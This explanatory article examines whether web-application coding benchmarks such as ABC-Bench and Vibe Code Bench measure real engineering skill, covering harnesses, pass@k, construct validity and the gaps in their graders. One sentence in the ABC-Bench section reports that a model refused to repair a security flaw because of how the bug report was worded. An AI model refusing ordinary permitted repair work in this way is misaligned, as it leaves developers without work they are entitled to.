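# Do coding-agent benchmarks built on web applications with logins and databases measure real engineering skill?

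## What these benchmarks test, and what a valid score would mean

Researchers and companies use coding-agent benchmarks to compare AI systems that write software. Each benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a procedure for marking the results. One growing family of these benchmarks uses ordinary business web applications, which have browser pages, a server, a database and user accounts. An AI system builds such an application from a written description or changes an existing one, and its score is the share of tests it passes. Model developers publish these scores. For example, Google's evaluation report for Gemini 4 Argon includes a result on Vibe Code Bench, a set of 100 web applications to build from scratch (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, 2026). Whether such a result is a sign of engineering skill,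 as readers often assume, depends on what the tests contain and on what "skill" means.

### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a terminal, a file editor and a browser. The model reads the request, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a command, and receives the result. It then chooses another action, and continues until it submits its work or reaches a limit. The software around the model, which includes the prompt, tools, loop and limits, is called the harness, or "scaffold" by some authors. Claude Code and OpenHands are harnesses.

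A score measures the model and the harness together. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared public leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found that the success rate ranged from 58.0% in one harness to 79.8% in another. These researchers work at Tessl, a vendor in this market, and the entries came from different organisations, each free to tune its harness to the test. But a more controlled comparison in *ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points the same way. GPT-5 solved about half of that benchmark's server-programming tasks in OpenHands and fewer than a fifth in a minimal harness.

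Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as one test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as the logic that marks some aspect of the attempt. The outcome is the state of the environment when the agent finishes. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For web applications, the grader is usually either a program that sends requests to the server and checks the replies, or a browser-agent grader, which is an AI agent that clicks through the finished application and reports whether each required step works. A workflow is the script for one such multi-step user task.

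### One request, and one change to the application

A full-stack application is a web application with a browser interface, a server and a database. The example from here on is a small clinic's booking application. A patient calls to move an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, and the doctor, who has already logged in, drags the appointment to its new slot on the calendar page. The next steps follow the general pattern in MDN's *Client-server overview*, a standard introduction for web developers.

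The browser sends the server a request with an address, such as /appointments/412, and a method, here PUT, which means "update this". The body of the request contains the new time, and the header contains a cookie, a short piece of text that lets the server recognise the doctor's login. Other programs can read and change the server's data through a set of addresses and methods called the REST API. Each pairing of an address with a method is an endpoint.

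Before the main code runs, the request passes through middleware, server code that runs on every request and often checks the login. The server first establishes who the user is (authentication), then decides what that user may see or do (authorization). OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software-security foundation, stresses the difference, since a user with a valid password is often not allowed to do everything the system can do. Scrimba's *auth vs authz*, written for student programmers, explains that a permission check that runs too early is checking a user the server has not yet identified.

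If the doctor lacks permission, the server returns the code 403, "Forbidden", and nothing changes. Otherwise the endpoint's code checks that the Thursday slot is free and sends an update to the database. The server and database typically communicate through the database's own protocol, according to Aalto University's *Server-Side Functionality with a Database*, so the browser never accesses the stored data directly. The database changes the row, the server returns the code 200 for success, and the calendar shows the appointment on Thursday.

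The clinic's owner now asks for a receptionist role that is allowed to reschedule appointments, and for a record of who changed what. This one-sentence request requires changes in four places.

- A schema migration, which is a scripted change to the structure of a database. It adds the new role and a table for the record, with columns for the appointment, the user, the old time, the new time and the moment of the change. It has to run on a database that already holds years of bookings.
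- The authorization check. Receptionists must be able to reschedule and must not gain anything else, such as access to medical notes. The developer can write this rule in the server code, or as row-level security, which means rules inside the database that decide which rows each user may read or write.
- The API endpoint for rescheduling. It must save the new time and the entry in the record together, so that neither exists without the other.
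- One screen, where receptionists find the reschedule button and the owner finds the history.

The sentence also leaves open whether a receptionist may cancel an appointment, whether the record covers the doctors' changes too, and whether anybody can edit the record afterwards. A human engineer would ask the owner or make a sensible choice and say so.

### Why the tests use web applications

Benchmarks use web applications partly because people build so many of them. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) covers software that people made largely by prompting an AI, and 96% of it is web applications. Of the 8,695 web applications in that sample, 984 were in active public use. Because the sample covers only what people make with AI tools, it doesn't show how much of professional engineers' work involves web applications.

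Web applications also run well in containers. A container is an isolated package that holds a program and everything it needs, so that it starts the same way on any machine. In ABC-Bench, the agent works in one container, and the evaluation system then builds and launches the agent's server in another. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) goes further and prescribes the frameworks and the database, because applications with a free choice of technology were too varied to evaluate consistently. As a result, the agent never has to choose a technology, which is part of an engineer's work.

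Finally, a grader can test a web application from outside. In *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark of server programs, the grader only sends HTTP requests to each program and checks the replies, so agents can organise their code however they like. One agent might write the clinic's record from the endpoint, and another might have the database write it automatically. A grader that moves an appointment and then requests the history gets the same answer from both. Benchmarks of bug fixes often allow less freedom. Gorinova and colleagues object that the tests in these benchmarks derive from one historical solution and can penalise equally good alternatives. But testing from outside can't show whether code is easy to maintain. A permission rule pasted into six files passes as easily as one shared rule, although the next person to change it will have to edit all six copies.

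Coding benchmarks progressed in stages from short tasks to whole applications. HumanEval, released in 2021, contains 164 short Python tasks with test cases, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024). In SWE-bench, which came later, agents resolve real bug reports in open-source repositories. The related work section of *VISTA* (2026) covers the latest stage, in which benchmarks such as WebGen-Bench and FullStack-Bench start from a written description and test a working application.

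### Counting successes

A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent may succeed at the clinic task in one trial and fail in the next. The usual measure, pass@1, is the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt. The more lenient pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k independent attempts.

If an agent tries the clinic task ten times and succeeds three times, its pass@1 on that task is 3/10, or 30%. Its pass@3 is estimated as the chance that three of the ten attempts, drawn at random, include at least one success. There are 120 ways to draw three attempts, and 35 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 35/120, about 71%. In general, with n attempts of which c are correct, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation*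 (2024) gives this formula, averaged over all the tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced HumanEval, shows that the simpler calculation 1 − (1 − 0.3)³, which gives 66% here, produces estimates that are too low on average.

The same agent scores 30% or 71% depending on the label. The higher figure is useful only to somebody who can tell the good attempt from the bad ones, and the clinic's owner probably cannot. Anthropic describes a stricter measure for such cases, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, while its pass@3 is above 98%.

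### Evidence that a score means what it seems to mean

Engineering skill is what social scientists call a construct, meaning that nobody can measure it directly, as they can height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models in general. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure.

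The idea comes from psychological testing. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) argued that validity is a property of the meaning of a score, not of the test itself. The US professional standards for testing, quoted in *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016), likewise define validity as how far evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. The same result on the clinic task could be good evidence for a clinic choosing a tool but poor evidence for a bank deciding how many engineers to employ.

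Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means the test is too narrow, as when a grader checks the receptionist's screen but never the record of changes. Construct-irrelevant variance means the score also depends on things outside the skill being tested. For example, an agent that designed the database well might fail because of an obscure container setting, or an agent might pass because its training data contained a dozen nearly identical booking applications. Messick conceded that what counts as irrelevant is contentious. The container setting is irrelevant if the claim is about database design, but it is part of the skill if the claim is about delivering software that runs.

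One of several kinds of evidence researchers look for is content validity, which concerns coverage. For the clinic, this means checking whether the tests exercise everything the owner's request involves, including migrating old bookings and refusing actions a receptionist may not take. A task's label doesn't show what the task covers. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) examines five repository benchmarks, three of which test "feature implementation". One of the three gives the agent the names and signatures of the functions to write, another contains only changes to existing functions, and the third has the agent restore code that the benchmark's builders deleted. The clinic's request needs both new code and changes to old code, and it comes with no function names.

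Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same ability. The clinic task would show this if the agents that do best on it also do best on web-development tasks that other people write and mark by different methods. Discriminant validity is weaker agreement with measures of different abilities, so the clinic task should rank agents differently from, say, a general-knowledge quiz. If it does not, the score may reflect something much broader than web development, or something irrelevant to it.

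That worry has some basis. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks of one capability, such as reasoning, often agreed with benchmarks of another capability as strongly as they agreed with each other. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject. The study excluded tasks with more than one turn, so it is not direct evidence about coding agents, and correlations alone cannot distinguish between at least two explanations of its result. One general ability may drive most scores, in which case a clinic score would predict a good deal about performance outside web development. Or the tests may all depend partly on something irrelevant, such as obeying instructions about format.

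Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome, such as accepted or reliable code. The clinic task has predictive validity if agents that score higher on it also write changes that the clinic's own developer accepts and that still work six months later. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) classifies this as criterion validity, the correlation of a score with some external standard. A benchmark's own verdict cannot supply that standard. Shayanfar and colleagues note that counting a task as resolved does not establish that the project's maintainers would accept the change. Evidence of predictive validity is hard to collect because it requires real projects, human reviewers and time.

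In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024, before most of the web-application benchmarks appeared.

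### Three claims a score might support

Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks like the clinic's. The most modest claim is that the agent can do these tasks. Supporting that claim requires a grader that marks correctly, enough trials to rule out luck, and a statement of which harness the agent used. This claim may be enough for a company whose work closely resembles the tasks.

A larger claim is that the agent can do web development. This claim covers tasks outside the test, so it depends on which tasks the test includes. Web developers work on fifteen-year-old code, slow pages and requests that two managers understand differently. If the test includes no such work, a high score supports a claim only about new, tidy applications. Similar results from independently built tests would help support the larger claim.

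The broadest claim is that the agent has general engineering skill. This covers compilers and control systems, as well as work that a benchmark may never include, such as working out what a client needs, designing an architecture, reviewing a colleague's code or keeping a system running for years. Berndt and colleagues infer that Vibe Code Bench targets "web development capability", and they advise interpreting any coding benchmark's score in terms of the capabilities its tasks exercise.

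The broad reading still has some support. To meet the clinic's request, an agent has to keep a database, a permission rule, a server and a screen consistent with one another, and much engineering outside the web also involves keeping several parts consistent. An agent that does this well may well be good at other work too. Finding out whether the ability carries over requires results from other kinds of software and from work that human engineers have reviewed and used.

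## Tests that send requests to the agent's server

When a program grades the agent's work by sending requests to its server, as in ABC-Bench, a task has six steps from instruction to grade.

1. The agent receives a repository, which is the folder holding a project's code, and a written instruction. For the clinic, this might be the booking application without its rescheduling code and a request to write that code.
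2. The agent works in a container, where it can read and edit files, install packages and run commands, for up to 100 turns.
3. In some tasks the agent must also write a Dockerfile, a short recipe for building a container in which the server can run.
4. When the agent submits its work or runs out of turns, the evaluation system builds a second container from the agent's files and starts the server there. If the server doesn't start, the task has failed, however good the code is.
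5. A test program outside the server sends HTTP requests. One test confirms that the server answers at all, and others use the endpoints.
6. The test program compares the code and contents of each reply with fixed values. The agent gets credit only if every comparison succeeds.

No person or language model judges the result, so the same server should get the same mark every time.

### Three checks for the clinic

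A grader for the clinic's rescheduling endpoint might include these checks.

| Check | Request | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed user | A logged-in receptionist sends PUT /appointments/412 with the new time, Thursday at 10:00 | Code 200, and a second request (GET /appointments/412) returns Thursday at 10:00 |
| Missing login | The same PUT request without a cookie | Code 401, "Unauthorized", and the appointment keeps its old time |
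| Wrong role | The same PUT request from a bookkeeper, who may only see invoices | Code 403, "Forbidden", and the appointment keeps its old time |

The first check needs its second request because a server could return 200 without saving anything. A server that kept the new time only in memory and lost it at the next restart would still pass. The grader would have to restart the server or read the database directly to catch this. The check also cannot establish that the server saves the appointment and the entry in the record of changes together. Testing that would require interrupting the server between the two writes.

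A server that rejects every request passes the second check, so that check is informative only alongside the first. The second check also tests only a missing cookie, and the middleware may handle an expired or forged cookie differently.

The third check reads the appointment again, which catches a server that saves the change before checking permissions. But it covers only one role at one endpoint. Whether a receptionist can open medical notes needs a separate test, and an application with five roles and forty endpoints has 200 such combinations. Requiring 403 can also be unfair, because some developers return 404, "Not Found", so that outsiders cannot learn which appointments exist. This is at least as safe as 403 but fails the check, so a fair instruction has to specify the code.

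### How ABC-Bench made its tasks

Yang and colleagues published ABC-Bench in January 2026. Its 224 tasks come from 127 open-source repositories and cover 8 programming languages and 19 web frameworks. C#, JavaScript, Java, PHP, Ruby and Go have between 29 and 43 tasks each, while Python has 10 and Rust has 4. The benchmark supplies a working container for 132 tasks, so the agent only writes code. In the other 92, the agent must also set up the environment and get the server running.

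Yang and colleagues used an AI agent to make most of the benchmark. They collected 2,000 repositories and gave GPT-5 a command line to work on them. In each suitable repository, the agent chose a group of related endpoints, wrote new tests for them and built a container to run the server. It then wrote the task instruction and replaced the code behind the endpoints with placeholders. This produced 600 candidate tasks, from which the researchers chose 224 to balance the languages and frameworks.

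Each task had to pass two automatic checks. Its tests had to succeed on the original code, which rules out tests that no server could pass, and fail once that code was removed. The second check is weak. In the example that Yang and colleagues print, the placeholder for the removed code raises an error whenever it is called, so almost any test that touches the endpoint will fail. This shows that the tests detect missing code, but they may not detect incorrect code. A stricter procedure would introduce small mistakes, such as omitting a permission check, and confirm that the tests catch them. Human reviewers also removed trivial tasks based on the descriptions and code changes, but the paper doesn't mention a manual review of the tests.

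The printed example is an ordering service. The test creates an order for one book, expects code 201 ("Created"), then fetches the order and checks that the item is a book. It doesn't check the quantity, so a server that lost it would pass. The missing code is three lines long, but real tasks can be larger than this illustration. One requires the agent to write four methods that handle comments in a blogging application and to enforce the rule that only a comment's author may delete it.

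ABC-Bench's 127 source repositories range from teaching material to production systems. At least 17 have names that mark them as teaching or demonstration material, with words such as "tutorial", "sample", "example", "toy" or "boilerplate" in the project's or owner's name. They supply 23 tasks. This count misses projects such as a Java version of RealWorld, a demonstration blog that developers rebuild in many frameworks to compare them. That repository alone supplies six tasks. Others are systems that many programmers depend on, such as rubygems.org and Packagist, the package directories for Ruby and PHP, which together supply six tasks. Still others are libraries that aren't mainly meant to run a server, such as a tool for debugging browser pages. The benchmark therefore contains some production code, but a typical task is closer to a small, public project than to a company's ten-year-old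 booking system.

### Getting the server to start

Yang and colleagues ran 11 models in the OpenHands harness, with three attempts per task. The table gives the average pass@1 for five of the models. The last two columns cover only the 92 tasks with environment setup.

| Model | All 224 tasks | Server started | All tests passed, if the server started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.2% | 77% | 80% |
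| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.1% | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 49.4% | 39% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 43.1% | 62% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.3% | 17% | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 14 points overall, and nearly all of that lead comes from environment setup. Multiplying the last two columns gives success rates on the 92 setup tasks of about 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 33% for GPT-5. On the 132 tasks that came with a working container, the rates calculated from the overall scores are roughly 64% and 61%. On this evidence, a company whose own tools already build and start its servers could reasonably treat the two models as equals, but the gap matters to a company that wants an agent to deliver a running service from scratch.

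Each model's figure in the last column covers a different set of tasks, so the column is an imperfect measure of coding ability. Qwen3-8B, a small model, does slightly better in that column than Sonnet 4.5, probably because the few servers it managed to start were for easy tasks.

Yang and colleagues also sorted three models' failures by cause. Of GPT-5's 107 failures, 35 came from missing files or packages, 30 from syntax errors in code or configuration files, and 30 from logic errors, meaning that the server ran but did the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues conclude that leading models mostly fail at complex business logic, but logic errors account for only 28% of GPT-5's failures. The conclusion fits Qwen3-Coder-480B a little better, with 49 logic errors out of 126 failures (39%).

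Three further experiments suggest how much these scores depend on the conditions of the test:

- For the setup tasks, the normal instruction includes an example Dockerfile and some notes. Without them, DeepSeek-V3.2's overall score fell from 50.1% to 42.0%. Since only the 92 setup tasks had lost anything, that is a drop of about 20 points on those tasks.
- With a limit of 25 turns instead of 100, the same model scored 21.4%. It was still improving between 75 and 100 turns, so a higher limit might have raised its score further.
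- Extra training on records of agents at work raised Qwen3-32B from 8.9% to 33.8%. Skill at operating the tools and persisting through errors seems to account for a large part of the score.

Scores for single languages are less reliable. Yang and colleagues describe a "distinct capability gap" in Rust, where most models solved no tasks, but the benchmark has only four Rust tasks, from two repositories.

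### What IDE-Bench covers

*IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under conditions that resemble an AI code editor such as Cursor. The company AfterQuery built the benchmark, which has ten tasks in each of eight repositories. The tasks include new features, bug fixes, restructuring and speed improvements. AfterQuery wrote the repositories for the benchmark and kept them off the internet so that no model could have trained on the solutions, although it has since released one repository as a sample.

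The agent has 17 tools. Most search, read and edit files, and one runs terminal commands. Four are for full-stack work: an API caller, a database query tool, a browser controller and a tester for live connections. An agent working on the clinic's application could use these to reschedule an appointment through the API and then check whether the row in the database had changed. When the agent finishes, the harness runs tests that the agent's file tools could not open. Many of these tests don't involve a server, because most of the repositories don't contain one.

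Only one of the eight repositories is an application like the clinic's. It is a document translator with a MongoDB database and a login, and it supplies 10 of the 80 tasks, including bookmarks, user management and changes to the login process. The harness provides the API caller and the database tool only for full-stack applications of this type. Two other repositories are web software, but their descriptions mention neither a database nor user accounts. One is a TypeScript system that notifies other programs of events, and the other is a Java application for monitoring smart-home devices. The remaining five are a command-line manager for eSIM cards, a memory profiler, a game engine, a code-quality analyser and a set of scripts for network logs.

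Mateega and colleagues ran 15 models with five attempts per task. On the first attempt (pass@1), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the most tasks, at 87.5%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 85.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 83.75%. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 31.25%, and Command R+ solved none. With only 80 tasks, the margin of error for the leaders is seven or eight points, so these scores don't reliably rank them. Over all five attempts, GPT-5.2 succeeded 84.2% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 83.2%, which reverses their order. GPT-5.2 also had the highest pass@5, at 95%.

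The averages hide a large difference between kinds of software. The next table gives success rates over all attempts.

| Repositories | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Python network scripts (1) | 98% | 98% |
| C and C++ programs, one partly in Python (4) | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| TypeScript and Node.js web software (2) | 79% | 76% |
| Java web application (1) | 64% | 54% |

Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 69% of the time across the three web repositories, compared with 92% across the other five. For GPT-5.2, the figures are 74% and 90%. Anyone who reads 87.5% as a web-development score will therefore overestimate the agent. Mateega and colleagues compared results across models and found that the translator, the only application with a database and a login, was the hardest repository.

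The researchers also propose calling a model production-ready if its pass@5 is above 85%, because models above this threshold gain little from extra attempts. This small gain is evidence of consistency on these 80 tasks, none of which involves a production system.

### Eleven tests out of twelve

IDE-Bench counts a task as solved only if every test passes. On one task in the event-notification repository, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each passed 11 of the 12 tests in all five attempts, so each scored zero. Opus 4.5 passed 92.3% of the tests on one of the translator tasks and also scored zero. Mateega and colleagues call these cases near misses and think the likely causes are output format and unusual inputs.

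All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small weaknesses. An agent with a 97% chance of passing each of 12 independent tests passes all 12 only 69% of the time. Real tests aren't independent, but the direction of the effect is the same, so an agent can fail three tasks in ten while getting nearly every detail right.

Whether it is too harsh to fail an application over one test depends on the test. If the clinic's server passes 11 checks and fails the twelfth by returning a date in the wrong format, a developer can fix the problem in a minute. If the twelfth check tests that a bookkeeper can't move appointments, an application that fails it isn't fit to use. Partial credit would give 91.7% in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish them either. A more useful report would separate the tests by how much their failure would harm the user.

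A near miss can also result from a fault in the task. When three models fail the same number of tests in every attempt, the instruction may be incomplete. Here, though, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max passed all 12 tests every time, so the requirement could at least be inferred. It is less clear whether the instructions were sufficient for the three tasks that no model solved. All three come from the web repositories, and Sonnet 4.5 passed 90% of the tests on one. The benchmark's reference solution passes, but its writers knew what the tests would require.

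The task with 11 passes out of 12 is also a weak example of web development. According to AfterQuery's *IDE-Bench* page, the task is to correct a calculation in a command-line script that summarises request records. The script belongs to a web project, but an agent can complete the task without sending any requests to a server. Mateega and colleagues attribute the difference between models partly to how they handle asynchronous code, in which a program continues while it waits for a reply.

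### The price of exact checks

A fixed test program can only call addresses that were chosen in advance. The instruction must therefore specify that rescheduling uses PUT on /appointments/412, what the request contains and which codes to return. This means somebody does some of the engineering before the agent begins, by turning the clinic owner's request into endpoints and rules.

ABC-Bench gives the agent details that tests sent as HTTP requests don't require. For the blog comments, the instruction names the Java file to edit, the four methods to write, the errors to raise and the existing function that checks who wrote a comment. The surrounding code is also complete, because the benchmark's builders created the task by removing working code from a finished application. The agent therefore rarely has to decide how the parts of the application should fit together.

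Yang and colleagues compare detailed prompts to well-written engineering specifications. The comparison is fair for some jobs, since many developers receive tickets that list the endpoints and error codes. A high score on ABC-Bench is reasonable evidence that an agent can implement such a ticket in a small project and, for the 92 setup tasks, get the result running, but it is poor evidence that the agent can write one.

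Both sets of scores are also old. The July 2026 conference version of ABC-Bench repeats the January results, and AfterQuery still listed the same 15 models that month. In August 2026, the developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026) reported newer results from a different test. Claude Opus 5 scored 58 out of 63, or 92%, and Claude Fable 5 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 each scored 57. The lowest of the 12 models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 65%. The best model on ABC-Bench's 33 Ruby tasks, most of which use Rails, had scored 55.6%. The two tests have different tasks, so comparing their scores doesn't measure progress, but ABC-Bench's published scores probably understate what current agents can do. The Rails developers also found that Gemini 3.7 Flash refused to repair a security flaw because of the wording of the bug report.

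## Whole applications graded through the browser

A grader that clicks through the finished application doesn't need to know its URLs or status codes. For example, it looks for a way to move an appointment to Thursday, then checks that the calendar shows it there. The instruction can therefore be a plain description of what the user wants, and the agent has to design the tables, endpoints and pages itself. Vibe Code Bench, which the evaluation company Vals AI released in November 2025, works this way. Vals AI calls it "zero to one" internally, meaning that the agent starts from nothing (Krishnan, 2025, *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*).

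### A short description and five hours

Of the 100 tasks, 24 are personal tools such as a habit tracker, 45 are products someone might start a business with, such as a parking-reservation service, and 31 are internal business tools, such as a system for approving purchases. GPT-5 drafted each description and its test scripts, and two product managers edited them. Tran and colleagues required every tested feature to be in the description or to be something a qualified engineer would clearly infer from it. The clinic owner's one-sentence request wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't specify who may cancel an appointment.

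The agent works in a modified version of OpenHands, with a terminal, a browser and database tools, for up to five hours per application. Few models came near the limit. GPT-5.3-Codex took 76 minutes on average and Claude Opus 4.6 took 21.

The prompt specifies much of the architecture. The agent must use React, a library for building browser pages, and Supabase, a ready-made back end that combines a PostgreSQL database with logins and file storage. So the agent configures a login system instead of writing one. The prompt also prohibits switching off row-level security.

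The prompt requires the application to send customers to a checkout page hosted by the payment company Stripe and, when they return, to check with Stripe whether the payment succeeded. A real shop would normally also use a webhook, a message that Stripe sends directly to the shop's server, because a customer can pay and close the browser before returning. Tran and colleagues list webhooks among the reasons payments make tasks harder, yet they instruct agents not to use them. The prompt also lists beautiful design as a top priority, although the grader gives no marks for it.

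When the agent submits, the evaluation system starts the application. If it doesn't start, every workflow fails. Otherwise a browser agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the published study, carries out each workflow in a fresh browser session and marks every step as passed or failed. Each application has between 6 and 23 workflows. The benchmark has 964 workflows with 10,131 steps, an average of about 10.5 steps per workflow. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and the benchmark score is the average over the 50 applications in the test set. The other 50 applications form a validation set.

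### Scores in March 2026

Tran and colleagues tested 16 models. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, at 61.8% with a standard error of 4.7 points. The table gives scores for four of the models and the average for all 16, with the number of applications in brackets.

| Model | All (50) | Personal tools (12) | New businesses (22) | Internal business tools (16) | No payments or email (37) | Payments and email (7) |
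|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% | 76.9% | 62.5% | 49.4% | 71.3% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6% | 56.6% | 63.1% | 50.7% | 63.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0% | 49.3% | 37.1% | 12.2% | 38.4% | 3.6% |
| GLM-5 | 23.4% | 44.2% | 21.6% | 10.1% | 27.6% | 7.7% |
| Average of 16 models | 29.5% | 43.0% | 29.9% | 18.6% | 34.2% | 13.5% |

The average model's score on internal business tools was less than half its score on personal tools, but Opus 4.6 scored only six points lower. Business tools often have several user roles, while personal tools usually have no login, so roles are a plausible cause of the gap. But Tran and colleagues don't separate the effect of roles from the effects of payments or application size.

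The drop for payments and email is larger, but it comes from only seven applications. Scores vary so much between applications that GPT-5.3-Codex's 29.6% has a standard error of about 13 points, assuming these seven vary as much as the whole set. The 42-point drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

As of March 2026, only 8.8% of the applications that the five best models built passed every tested workflow, and 12.8% passed none. The 61.8% figure is therefore not the chance of getting a working application.

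### What went wrong in the failed workflows

Tran and colleagues sorted the failed workflows of applications that did start.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| A feature from the description was missing | 46.7% |
| Sign-up or login didn't work, or a user couldn't get the right role | 20.4% |
| The application blocked an action that it should have allowed | 14.8% |
| A page didn't display properly or the grader couldn't reach it | 6.0% |
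| The server saved wrong data or mishandled an operation | 1.9% |
| Other | 10.2% |

More than a third of the failures therefore involve access. Faulty row-level security rules usually caused the wrongly blocked actions. In the clinic's application, for example, a rule might let patients read their own appointments but not create any, so every booking fails.

These are all cases of too little access. A grader finds them as soon as it tries something ordinary, but it finds too much access only if a script includes a forbidden action. Tran and colleagues' example scripts for Zeeter, a small social network, include some forbidden actions but miss others. One script checks that guests can't like, comment or follow. Another is meant to check that members can edit and delete only their own posts, but all eight of its steps involve one member's own post. None of the ten scripts includes an attempt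 to delete someone else's post, so an application that let any member delete any post would pass them all.

The 1.9% figure for wrong data needs similar caution, because a browser agent can check only what the pages display, and a script may never open the page that would show the error.

The benchmark's current leaderboard page, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), also describes errors that its staff found in agents' logs. A common one involved the address of the Supabase server. React pages run in the user's browser, so the agent must insert this address when it builds the pages. Many agents supplied it through env_file, a setting that takes effect only when the container runs, after the pages are built. The best models found the cause, while weaker ones spent many turns on it or never solved it. The sample configuration in the prompt includes env_file, which may have misled some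 agents.

Agents that tested their own work more in the browser scored higher. Across the 16 models, the number of browser actions per application correlated with the score at r = 0.72, and the correlation was the same after Tran and colleagues controlled for how long each model worked. The number of file edits barely correlated with the score (r = 0.09). GPT-5.2 averaged 26.4 browser actions per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 9.4 and scored 37.9%.

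Checking the running application before handing it over is good engineering practice, so this result is some evidence for the benchmark's validity. But the correlation is based on only 16 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.90. The amount of testing was not randomly assigned, so stronger models may simply test more. An agent that clicks through its application is also using the same procedure as the grader, and it would gain less from doing so if the marks depended on readable code or safe migrations.

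### The 90% rule

Suppose the clinic's application has a ten-step workflow that tests privacy. In the first nine steps, the grader signs up two patients, books an appointment for each and checks that both appear correctly. In the tenth, it tries to open the first patient's record from the second patient's account, which the application should refuse. If the record opens, the workflow still passes because 90% of its steps succeeded. If the other workflows pass too, the application scores 100% even though any patient can read any other patient's record.

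Tran and colleagues chose the threshold to tolerate minor errors, but it treats a misplaced button and a privacy breach alike, as partial credit would on IDE-Bench.

The tolerance also depends on how many steps the writer divided the script into. With nine steps, one failure leaves 88.9% and the workflow fails. A workflow with ten to nineteen steps can pass with one failure, and one with twenty steps can pass with two. If each step had an independent 95% chance of success, a nine-step workflow would pass 63% of the time and a ten-step workflow 91%. Real steps aren't independent, since a broken login makes the steps after it fail too, but splitting one step into two can still change the result. Zeeter's script on guest restrictions has nine steps, so an application has to pass them all. Its scripts on following and on likes have eleven each, so an application could fail to notify a member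 of a new follower and still pass.

Vals AI dropped the rule on November 23, 2026, with version 1.1.1. A workflow now passes only when every step succeeds. A second model checks each failed step against screenshots and other records, and the failure counts only if they support it. The two changes belong together because tolerating some failed steps is useful when the grader makes mistakes. Vals AI also repaired or removed ambiguous and impossible steps, then regraded the existing applications without having the models rebuild them, and all scores fell.

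On December 3, 2026, the leaders were:

| Model | Score | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% | $22.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | $19.73 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2% | $6.76 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% | $3.23 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, in seventeenth place, scored 74.6% for $0.58. None of the 16 models from March is on this leaderboard, and the grading has changed, so the rise from 61.8% to 83.5% is an inexact measure of progress. If anything, it understates progress, because the newer models were graded under the stricter rule.

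The new rule closes the gap only within a workflow. An application with ten workflows that fails only the privacy one still scores 90%, and the leaderboard averages that score with those of the other applications. Vals AI notes that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test. The company, which ranks other firms' models, labels the benchmark proprietary and has announced a plan to give outsiders access.

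### ViBench and changes to existing code

Vibe Code Bench covers only new applications, but the clinic already has one and wants it changed. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) tests both building new applications and changing existing ones, using 15 applications. Most of the researchers work at Replit, which sells a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent, or at Georgian, an investment firm. Georgian first invested in Replit in August 2025 and led its $400 million funding round in March 2026. Vaezipoor writes in *Vibe Check* that the joint research contributed to the second investment.

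The team began with applications that Replit's users had built, removed identifying details, and wrote requirements inspired by them. One is a booking system for a barber shop, similar to the clinic's. The tasks therefore reflect what Replit's customers want, but the researchers' wording is probably clearer than the average customer's. The requirements don't prescribe any technology. A browser agent follows test plans that people wrote, and in the researchers' comparison it agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 steps.

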